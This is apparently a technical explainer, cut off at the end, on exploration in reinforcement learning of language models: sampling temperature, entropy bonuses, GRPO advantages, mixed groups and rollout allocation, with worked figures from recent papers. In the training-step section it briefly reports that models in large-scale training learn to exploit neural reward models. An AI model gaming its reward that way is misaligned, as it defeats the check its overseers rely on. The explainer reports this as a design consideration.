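# Exploration through sampling temperature and entropy bonuses in policy-gradient training of language models

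## How does a language model explore during reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Exploration means taking actions other than the one the program is currently most likely to take. Without it, training cannot compare that action with alternatives.

A large language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, such as a short word, part of a longer one, or a few digits. It explores by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes. Two settings influence how varied the draws are. The sampling temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before each draw. An entropy bonus adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for keeping the distribution spread out. Researchers developed both ideas before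 large language models, on problems with far fewer possible actions.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences between answers. Most experiments on temperature and entropy use a later variant, in which a program scores each answer by checking it against the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code. This score is called a verifiable reward.

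### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the settings of one such run, which trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, at a sampling temperature of 1. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to twice that late in training.

A program then scored every answer. For maths it compared the final result with the known one, and for competition code it ran test cases. A second reward of equal weight was given for format, mainly for putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek-AI didn't use neural networks to grade reasoning tasks because it had observed that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit them. An update then changed the model's weights to make answers that scored above the average of their group of 16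 more likely and answers below it less likely.

After 10,400 steps of this, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had gone from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The *policy* is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, based on the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training, or one complete episode if the model also uses tools. The *G* rollouts for the same prompt form a *group* (here *G* = 16). The *pass rate* *p* is the probability that one rollout for a given prompt is correct.

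In this step, the model learns only from differences in reward among the answers it wrote, and it is never shown a correct solution. If all 16 answers to a question get the same reward, that question contributes no reward signal, so training depends on *mixed groups*, in which the answers did not all get the same reward.

### Logits, temperature and entropy

For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$, $s$ for the text so far and $T$ for the sampling temperature:

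$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u / T)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$, the model samples from its unchanged probabilities. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits, which flattens the distribution, and a lower one sharpens it. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so all 16 answers in a group would be the same.

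How spread out a distribution is can be put into one number, its entropy:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s)\,\log \pi(v \mid s)$$

The *token entropy* at one position in the text is zero when one token has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. *Policy entropy* is the average token entropy over the tokens of sampled answers. *Entropy collapse* is a fall in policy entropy towards zero during training, after which rollouts are nearly alike.

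A toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0 shows the scale of the effect (entropies use the natural logarithm):

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |

Raising the temperature shifts probability from the model's higher-ranked tokens to its lower-ranked ones without changing their order. The shift doesn't depend on which of the lower-ranked tokens would be worth trying.

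In a real answer, entropy varies a lot from one position to the next, which an average over thousands of tokens doesn't show. Yang and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that tokens where the text plans or changes direction have higher entropy than tokens that carry out a step already chosen.

In a typical reinforcement learning problem, the learner picks an action and the environment responds partly by chance. When a language model writes text, the next state is the old text with the new token appended, so all the randomness comes from the policy. If the policy stops varying, the model will give the same response every time it sees the same prompt. Tool use is an exception, since a search engine or a code interpreter adds text that the model did not choose.

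### From rewards to an update

The basic rule is more than thirty years old. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of algorithms under the name REINFORCE. For a prompt $x$ and a sampled answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ with respect to the model's weights $\theta$ is

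$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in weight space that makes one sampled token more likely. The factor in front is the *advantage*, the reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$. It measures how much better the answer did than a reference level, and it sets the size and sign of the update. Williams proved that, with one learning rate for all weights, the average update follows the gradient of expected reward exactly for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output. He also found in practice that a good baseline speeds up learning a great deal.

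The rule gives every token of a correct answer the same credit, including tokens in an abandoned detour. Williams described his version of the rule for long episodes as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times" and reported that it was especially slow.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the method behind *DeepSeek-R1*. It takes the baseline from the group itself. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$:

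$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the update reinforces each correct answer more strongly when fewer answers are correct.

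RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a close relative of GRPO, compares each answer with the mean of the *other* answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLOO's advantage equals the deviation from the full group mean times $G/(G-1)$, so the choice of baseline changes the advantage only by a constant factor. The more substantive difference is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which introduces a small bias.

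REINFORCE assumes that the answers come from the current policy, a condition called *on-policy* training. Large runs bend this assumption for speed. *DeepSeek-R1* describes batches of 8,192 answers, split at random into 16 parts with one update for each. The first update is on-policy. By the sixteenth, the weights have changed fifteen times since the model wrote the answers, and the data is slightly *off-policy*. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method from which GRPO takes its objective, handles the mismatch with a ratio and a limit:

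$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \min\big(w_t A,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The ratio is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and it corrects for the data having come from an earlier version of the model. The limit on this ratio is called *clipping*. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token sampled at probability 0.10 is no longer pushed up once it reaches 0.12 if its advantage is positive, and no longer pushed down once it reaches 0.08 if its advantage is negative. DeepSeek-AI writes the ratio for the whole answer, while Petrenko and colleagues write it for each token. DeepSeek-AI also used a much looser limit, $\varepsilon = 10$, in the first reinforcement learning stage of the final R1 model. It warned that a low value cuts off the gradient for many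 tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

The probabilities in these formulas also depend on a temperature. The *learner temperature* is the one used to compute them in the training loss, and it can differ from the temperature used to sample the answers.

The last common ingredient is the *KL penalty* (after Kullback and Leibler, who defined the underlying measure of difference between distributions). It charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that training started from. GRPO subtracts $\beta$ times the following estimate from the objective:

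$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} - 1$$

This is zero when both models give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise. DeepSeek-AI set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty in that run slowed the model's drift but did not keep it close to its starting point.

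To measure the outcome, researchers often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a single prompt with pass rate $p$ and independent samples,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

so a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a pass@16 of 56%. Benchmark figures average this over many problems, and there pass@1 and pass@k can come apart. Take a test of two problems. A model that solves each of them half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of almost 100%. A model that always solves one and never the other has the same pass@1, but its pass@16 is also 50%. Single-answer accuracy cannot tell these two models apart, which is why studies of exploration usually report both numbers.

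### Why not simply try random actions?

Classic reinforcement learning often explores more bluntly. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) trained agents to play Atari video games, and several of these agents used a rule called ε-greedy (this ε is unrelated to the clipping limit). The agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. ε started at 1, which made play entirely random, and fell over the first four million frames to a final value drawn at random from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01.

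This works tolerably well in a game with at most 18 joystick actions. A random move to the left is rarely fatal, and it always leaves the game in a legal position from which play can continue.

Random actions do much more harm in text. If a training run replaced 5% of tokens with random items from the vocabulary, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 50 stray tokens, such as word fragments, pieces of computer code and characters from other scripts. The chance of an answer with no stray tokens would be $0.95^{1000}$, or about 5 in $10^{23}$. Even at a rate of one token in a thousand, about 63% of such answers would contain at least one. Each stray token can also damage the rest of the answer, because all later tokens depend on the text before them.

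Replacing tokens at random would also rarely lead to useful solutions. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If a solution needs a particular unusual token at a particular place, replacing 5% of tokens with uniformly random ones has about a 4 in ten million chance of putting it there. The model's own distribution might give that token a 1% chance.

Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learned to predict ordinary text, makes exploration workable. An Atari agent starts from random weights and has to discover which actions do anything. A pretrained model gives nearly all its probability to tokens that could plausibly come next, so 16 samples at temperature 1 are usually all readable attempts at the problem. Some use different methods or make different mistakes, and checking their results can distinguish them.

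The same property also limits the search. If the starting model would write the needed argument once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains it about 0.16% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can produce many versions of a solution that all follow the same high-level strategy, because most exploration methods act on single tokens rather than on the plan of an answer. If that strategy is hopeless, training gains little more from 16 differently worded attempts than from one.

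### Two levers

Sampling temperature and the entropy bonus are both used for exploration, but they act at different points of the training step.

Sampling temperature acts when the model draws its answers. It changes which rollouts end up in the group and leaves the reward alone. An engineer can raise it for one step and lower it for the next, or use one value in training and another when the model goes into service. Its effect on the weights is indirect, through the answers that the update gets to see. (Drawing at one temperature and computing the loss at another also makes the data off-policy, which is a complication of its own.)

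An entropy bonus acts on the objective. In place of the expected reward $J$, training maximizes

$$J + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[H]$$

where $H$ is the token entropy and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight against the reward. The gradient now pushes the weights towards a flatter distribution, and the change stays in the model after training ends.

An entropy bonus also changes which policy is optimal. If two answers are equally correct, the reward alone does not distinguish a policy that always gives the first from one that alternates between them. The bonus favours alternating, as intended. But suppose the policy makes a single choice between a right action with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. The policy that maximizes reward plus a bonus with weight $\lambda$ picks the right action with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\lambda})$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ that is 99.995%, so errors are negligible.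 For $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 88%, so even a perfectly trained policy would make the mistake 12% of the time. Sampling temperature does not change the objective, although a high temperature will produce mistakes while it is in use.

### Where the entropy bonus came from

Entropy bonuses are meant to address a problem that appears in Williams's early analysis of REINFORCE. One of the simplest REINFORCE algorithms, for a learner with two actions, always ends up choosing a single action with certainty. Williams noted that this can be the worse action, even though the average update at every step favors the better one. He compared the process to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which can occasionally end at the left barrier even if it is biased to the right. Once the learner stops varying its actions, it cannot correct the mistake. A related tendency appears in language-model training,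 where policy entropy falls as rewards rise.

In *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Williams and Peng (1991) used several variants of REINFORCE to search for the maxima of test functions. One variant included a strategy of maximizing entropy, and it did especially well on tasks with a more hierarchical structure. The simulations were small and used artificial functions, and the benefit was specific to that kind of task.

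The entropy bonus reached deep learning through A3C, the most successful of the algorithms that Mnih and colleagues tested. A3C samples actions from a softmax policy, much as a language model samples tokens. The researchers added the policy's entropy to the objective, a technique they credited to Williams and Peng, and reported that this improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on a poor deterministic policy. They used a coefficient of 0.01 for the Atari games and 0.0001 for simulated robots with continuous movements, where the entropy is a different quantity.

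*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gave entropy a larger role. Its algorithm, also built for continuous control, maximizes the sum of reward and $\alpha$ times entropy over a whole episode. Future entropy counts towards the value of a present action, so the agent gains by reaching situations in which it can still vary its actions. The paper contrasts this with earlier methods, such as A3C, that use entropy only as a regularizer, an added term that stabilizes training. It calls $\alpha$ the "temperature", which fits because the best policy under its objective is a softmax of action values divided by $\alpha$. However, $\alpha$ weights entropy in the training objective, as the coefficient of an entropy bonus does, and is different from the sampling temperature.

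Entropy bonuses for language models mostly follow A3C, which adds an entropy term to the loss with a small coefficient. Yang and colleagues found no work that trains a language model as soft actor-critic does, by passing gradients from a learned value function back into the policy. The formula has changed little, but the action space is much larger. The maximum entropy of a single choice rises from 2.9 nats with 18 joystick actions to 11.8 nats with 128,000 tokens, and a distribution near that higher maximum puts almost all of its probability on tokens that make no sense in context.

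## When does a group of sampled answers contain a learning signal?

GRPO calculates a rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers to a maths problem are right (reward 1) or all eight are wrong (reward 0), every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, follow common practice and set the advantage to 0. *BV-Blend* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which also gives 0.

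When every answer in a group gets the same reward, a KL penalty or an entropy bonus can still change the weights, but neither depends on which answers were right.

If one answer in eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right and one is wrong, the wrong answer gets −2.65 and each right answer gets +0.38.

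### How often groups split

If the pass rate is $p$ and the $G$ rollouts are independent, all of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The rest of the time the group is mixed:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
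| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to define medium difficulty. With groups of eight, any pass rate from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a mixed group at least 83.2% of the time. For very hard prompts, the chance of a mixed group is roughly $Gp$, so doubling the group size roughly doubles it.

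For a right-or-wrong reward and a fixed group size, the probability of a mixed group depends only on the pass rate $p$. Sampling temperature therefore affects how common mixed groups are only by changing $p$.

Real problem sets contain many prompts with success rates near 0 or 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems, each with the results of 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. At $G = 8$, the formula estimates that 44% of the groups would be unanimous, close to the 43% found by drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts. Even at $G = 64$, the figure was 17%.

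Bay and Yearick say that 11.2% of the problems give no learning signal at any group size, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. This is slightly too strong, because a model with a 1% pass rate on a problem has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Some of these problems would therefore get both correct and incorrect answers in a larger sample.

Measurements from training runs look similar. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with groups of eight answers. Averaged over the run, 45.8% of groups were mixed on maths and 37.2% on logic puzzles. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes two runs with four answers per prompt, in which 108 and 60 of 256 groups were mixed at the last logged iteration.

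The share also changes as the model improves. Hard prompts move into the middle range and start to split, while prompts the model has mastered stop splitting.

### The standard deviation as the size of the update

Bay and Yearick prove an identity that shows how much a mixed group contributes to the update. Each rollout has a direction in weight space that makes it more likely. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average of these directions over the right answers and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the wrong ones. The update is then the group's standard deviation times $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$. In the example with one right answer in eight, the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer has a coefficient of 2.65/8 = 0.33, and the seven wrong answers together have a coefficient of −7 × 0.378/8 = −0.33.

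The same thing happens for any number $k$ of right answers. Each right answer has advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and there are $k$ of them, so averaging over the group gives them a total weight of $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$. Since $\sigma^2 = k(G-k)/G^2$ for rewards of 0 and 1, this is $\sigma^2/\sigma = \sigma$. The update from one prompt is therefore

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

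The identity is exact for the first, on-policy update, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty. Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as exactly the size of the update, which holds in their simplest model because the difference $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ always has length 1. In a language model, that length also varies between prompts, so the size of the update depends on both $\sigma$ and the length.

Three common methods treat $\sigma$ differently. GRPO divides by it, while Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") omits the division. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a 2025 training recipe with an asymmetric clipping limit, keeps the division and discards groups in which $\sigma$ is zero.

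| Method | Update from one prompt | Factor with 1 of 8 right | Factor with 4 of 8 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | $\sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Dr. GRPO | $\sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| DAPO | as GRPO, mixed groups only | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A lopsided group counts 66% as much as an evenly split group in GRPO and 44% as much in Dr. GRPO. In the limit of large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average pass rate, while GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This function's slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO weights a small gain in pass rate by 2 at $p = 0.5$ and by 4.6 at $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$.

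Bay and Yearick simulated the consequences with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable number. The simulation contained no language model, and learning one prompt could not help with another. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had a mean pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. The difference is hard to see with actual models. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) compared training methods by average accuracy over eight maths benchmarks. A 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.24% with GRPO and 34.23% with Dr. GRPO, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 42.80% and 42.51%.

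DAPO's filter helps by replacing groups whose answers all receive the same reward with groups whose rewards differ. Removing a same-reward group doesn't change what its prompt contributes to the gradient, which is zero either way.

### Different answers with the same reward

Varied text gives GRPO a learning signal only if it leads to varied rewards. Eight answers that use different methods and reach different wrong results all get 0 under a right-or-wrong check, so their advantages are the same as for eight copies of one wrong answer. Two answers that are identical except for a sign error in the last line of one do produce a signal, because only the other is correct.

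Rewards can also vary without providing a learning signal. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, includes a baseline that adds a small random number to each rollout's reward. Groups whose rollouts all received the same original reward then nearly always pass a filter that removes zero-variance groups, although the differences within them are pure chance. Making the random numbers smaller would hardly help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales even tiny differences up to advantages of ordinary size.

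In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of restoring a learning signal in groups where every answer is correct. They trained two Qwen3 models on about 4,300 maths problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Training on solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
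| No training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Extra reward for an unusual approach | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Three imaginary zero rewards added to each group | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers in each group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Both models performed worse with an extra reward for answers that took a different approach from the rest of their group than with plain GRPO. Imaginary zero rewards give every correct answer the same positive advantage, so the update is nonzero but does not favor one answer over another. Adding them helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. The best results came from asking the model for incorrect solutions and putting two of them into each group. These solutions are off-policy because the model wrote them in response to a different instruction, but they provide a contrast between correct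 answers and actual mistakes.

A finer-grained reward is another way to tell answers apart. For problems with a low pass rate, Liu and colleagues split the task into sub-questions with checkable answers and gave partial credit for each one solved in order. Eight failed answers can then get different scores, depending on how far each one got. Qwen3-8B trained with this reward averaged 65.86% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 55.80% for GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The sub-questions must be prepared in advance, and here a model generated them.

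### Dynamic sampling and larger groups

DAPO handles unanimous groups with *dynamic sampling*, which generates more groups than the update needs, checks the rewards, and keeps only the mixed ones. *ReToolSQL* (2026), for example, trains a model to write database queries. For every group the update needs, it draws 12 candidate prompts and generates 16 answers to each. It keeps mixed groups until the batch is full, and if there are too few, it leaves the remaining places empty. Filling one place can therefore take up to 192 answers. The system saves computation later by not running the compute-heavy training step on groups that would contribute nothing.

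Other descriptions of dynamic sampling have the system return to the same prompt until it splits. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of answers needed to see at least one success and one failure:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

The average number of samples needed to get both a right and a wrong answer is 3 at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. Resampling a prompt until its answers are mixed also misrepresents its difficulty. If a system redraws groups of eight until one is mixed, a prompt with a 1% pass rate will have, on average, about 13% right answers in the group used for the update.

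In Bay and Yearick's simulation, performance on the hardest prompts improved fastest with dynamic sampling. But dynamic sampling required 3.5 times as many samples, and the extra samples went mainly to very easy and very hard prompts.

In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how many rollouts different methods needed to reach the same accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 16.0 million rollouts with GRPO and 42.0 million with DAPO to reach 44.0% on a set of maths benchmarks. By this measure, filtering out unanimous groups was worse than keeping them. However, their version of DAPO generated three times as many groups as it needed at every step, regardless of how many were mixed. A version that stops once the batch is full would use fewer rollouts early in training.

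Graphs of accuracy against training steps can hide this extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that a "step" under dynamic sampling usually means one update, which may take several rounds of sampling. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) describes the amount of extra sampling as random and growing as the policy saturates, because the system has to search through more and more solved prompts to find one that still gets both right and wrong answers.

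Larger groups are the simplest alternative. They are more likely to contain both passing and failing answers, and their average update is closer to its large-group limit. Bay and Yearick calculate that with a group of eight, the average update reaches 93% of that limit for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, and 54% at a pass rate of 0.05. Reaching 95% takes 11 rollouts at the higher pass rate and 69 at the lower. A single group size for all prompts is therefore too large for some and too small for others. In the Big-Math figures, going from 8 rollouts per prompt to 64 raises the share of mixed groups from 56% to 83%. But a thousand rollouts produce 70 mixed groups at the smaller size and 13 at the larger, although each of the 13 gives a more precise comparison.

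### Allocating rollouts and predicting splits

A training system can give more rollouts to prompts whose sampled answers are likely to include both right and wrong ones. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) derives a rule for dividing a fixed budget of rollouts. The total error is smallest when the number of rollouts for prompt $i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the gradient estimate from one rollout. Since $\sigma_i$ is not known in advance, the method substitutes an estimate of $p(1-p)$ from the prompt's earlier results, where $p$ is its pass rate. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 then gets 2.8 times as many rollouts as one at 0.1.

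Allocation methods differ mainly in how they estimate $p$. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts it with a statistical model and sets a minimum and a maximum number of rollouts for each prompt. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) starts with eight rollouts for every prompt and distributes the rest unevenly, keeping the total the same as if every prompt had received 32. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops at the first correct answer. If none appears, it puts an earlier correct answer to the same prompt into the group.

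Kim and colleagues tested their own allocation method, Pilot-Commit. In the setting with 64 rollouts per prompt, it draws three times as many prompts as the update needs and samples 16 answers to each. It keeps the prompts where between 12.5% and 75% of answers are right and generates 48 more answers for each of them. They chose a range that extends further below 50% than above it because, as training goes on, hard prompts tend to move towards an even split of right and wrong answers, while easy ones tend to move away from it.

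| | GRPO | Pilot-Commit | DAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts per step, 14B model | 8,192 | 12,288 | 24,576 |
| Seconds per step, 14B model | 248 | 299 | 453 |
| Rollouts to reach 47.3% accuracy, 8B model | 1.56 million | 1.04 million | 2.70 million |

Each Pilot-Commit step takes more compute than a GRPO step, but the model needs fewer steps. The advantage shrinks when the rollout budget is small. With 16 rollouts per prompt, half go into the pilot stage, and for two of the four model sizes Pilot-Commit needed about as many rollouts as GRPO to reach the target.

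Pilot-Commit also stops sampling prompts that the model solved in every pilot attempt. In a separate GRPO run, 81.2% of prompts that were fully solved in the second pass through the data were still fully solved in the third. Permanently removing solved prompts therefore loses some signal from those the model later fails to solve every time. But removal cut the number of rollouts per step by 23% and left peak accuracy almost unchanged (46.8% with removal, 46.9% without).

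A pilot stage still generates rollouts for prompts that it then rejects. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead scores the difficulty of a prompt before generating anything. *Follow the Mixed Groups* samples prompts whose estimated pass rates are close to those of recent groups that contained both successes and failures. It shrinks its estimates towards the middle when data are scarce, because no successes in four attempts is much weaker evidence about a prompt than no successes in four hundred.

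These methods ask whether a prompt would split now. Ellison and colleagues try to predict whether it will split later. They first train a copy of the model on 512 prompts for six passes. Then they estimate the pass rate of every prompt in the pool before and after this trial, from four answers each time. The score of a prompt is

$$\big[1 - p_1^G - (1-p_1)^G\big] \times \big[(1-p_0)^G - (1-p_1)^G\big]$$

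where $p_0$ is the pass rate before the trial and $p_1$ the pass rate after it, and the score is zero if the pass rate fell. The first factor is the chance of a mixed group after the trial. The second is the drop in the chance that every answer is wrong. With $G = 8$, a prompt that goes from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.41. One that goes from 0.55 to 0.92 scores 0.001, although its pass rate rose more, because it was already splitting and will soon stop.

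Sampling prompts according to this score raised the share of mixed groups on maths from 45.8% to 60.7% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. Dynamic sampling alone reached 38.5% accuracy, and combining the two methods reached 40.1%. The trial and the scoring used 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run. The run with the score matched the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO after 68.5% of training, so the net saving was about 17% of the rollouts. The scores are specific to one model, group size and reward, so they need to be checked again if any of these changes, and another trial may be needed.

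### Spurious advantages

All of these methods treat a mixed group as useful. Wang and colleagues object that some right answers in a mixed group are lucky guesses, and that GRPO reinforces them as strongly as sound reasoning. A lucky guess is reinforced most when right answers are rare. If one rollout in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer in an evenly split group.

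On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Suppose the model reasons its way to the answer in 10% of rollouts and guesses in the other 90%. Its pass rate is then 32.5%, but only 31% of its right answers come from reasoning. Wang and colleagues find that guesses can also be right on ordinary maths data, since 55.95% of the problems in a widely used training set of about 7,500 have answers from a limited range. For most of those problems, however, a guess is unlikely to be right. A random guess has a 4.8% chance in the largest category, whole numbers from −10 to 10, and a 0.5% chance for whole numbers from −100 to 100.

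Lucky guesses probably add noise more than they teach the model to guess. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and right answers reached by reasoning never have a negative advantage, so the advantages of the guesses must sum to zero or less. In the four-option example, with a large group, a guess has an average advantage of −0.16 and a reasoned right answer has +1.44. GRPO therefore discourages guessing on average as long as some rollouts succeed by reasoning, but if none do, the update for that question is all noise.

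Wang and colleagues propose giving every right answer the same advantage, however rare it is, and scaling the advantages of the wrong answers so that the group's advantages still sum to zero. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy from GRPO's 34.24% to 36.61%. Accuracy improved most on multiple-choice tests, rising from 65.62% to 71.88% on SAT-Math and from 29.53% to 35.43% on AQuA. The SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, so that gain is probably four questions. On MATH-500, where answers are free-form, accuracy fell from 56.60% to 53.60%.

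The comparison with DAPO makes these gains harder to interpret. In the same experiment, DAPO averaged 36.27%, matched the new method on SAT-Math and scored slightly higher on AQuA, at 36.22%. It therefore achieved most of the improvement on multiple-choice questions while still giving rare successes a large advantage, the supposed cause of the problem.

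## What does sampling temperature change in the text and in the gradient?

Sampling temperature acts on one token at a time, while the reward depends on the whole answer. Suppose that partway through a solution, the model has three candidates for the next token. Token A continues in the usual way and has a logit of 3, token B starts a sensible alternative and has a logit of 2, and token C is a mistake and has a logit of 0.

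| Temperature | A (usual) | B (alternative) | C (mistake) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 multiplies the probability of token B by 1.3 and that of the less likely token C by 3.5. The log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their logits, divided by $T$, so a higher temperature shrinks the widest gaps by the largest amount. An engineer who raises the temperature to sample B more often therefore increases the probability of C by a larger factor.

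A real vocabulary also has a long tail of unlikely tokens. If we add 100,000 tokens that make no sense at this point, each with a logit of −15, their combined probability is 0.1% at temperature 1, 0.3% at 1.06, 2% at 1.2, 27% at 1.5 and 87% at 2. Real tails are less even, and at many positions the leading token is much further ahead, so the temperature at which text becomes incoherent differs between models.

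Raising the chance of a stray token from 0.1% to 0.3% per token increases the share of 1,000-token answers with at least one stray token from 63% to 95%.

Sampling at a higher temperature also produces text in which the model's next-token predictions are more uncertain. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, Pan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on answers sampled at temperature 0.8 or 1, and computed the model's token entropy at temperature 1 in both cases. Over the first five training steps, this entropy averaged 0.28 to 0.30 nats on answers sampled at 0.8 and 0.74 to 0.96 nats on those sampled at 1. The weights had hardly changed by then, so nearly all of the difference must come from the text.

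### Heat and mixed groups

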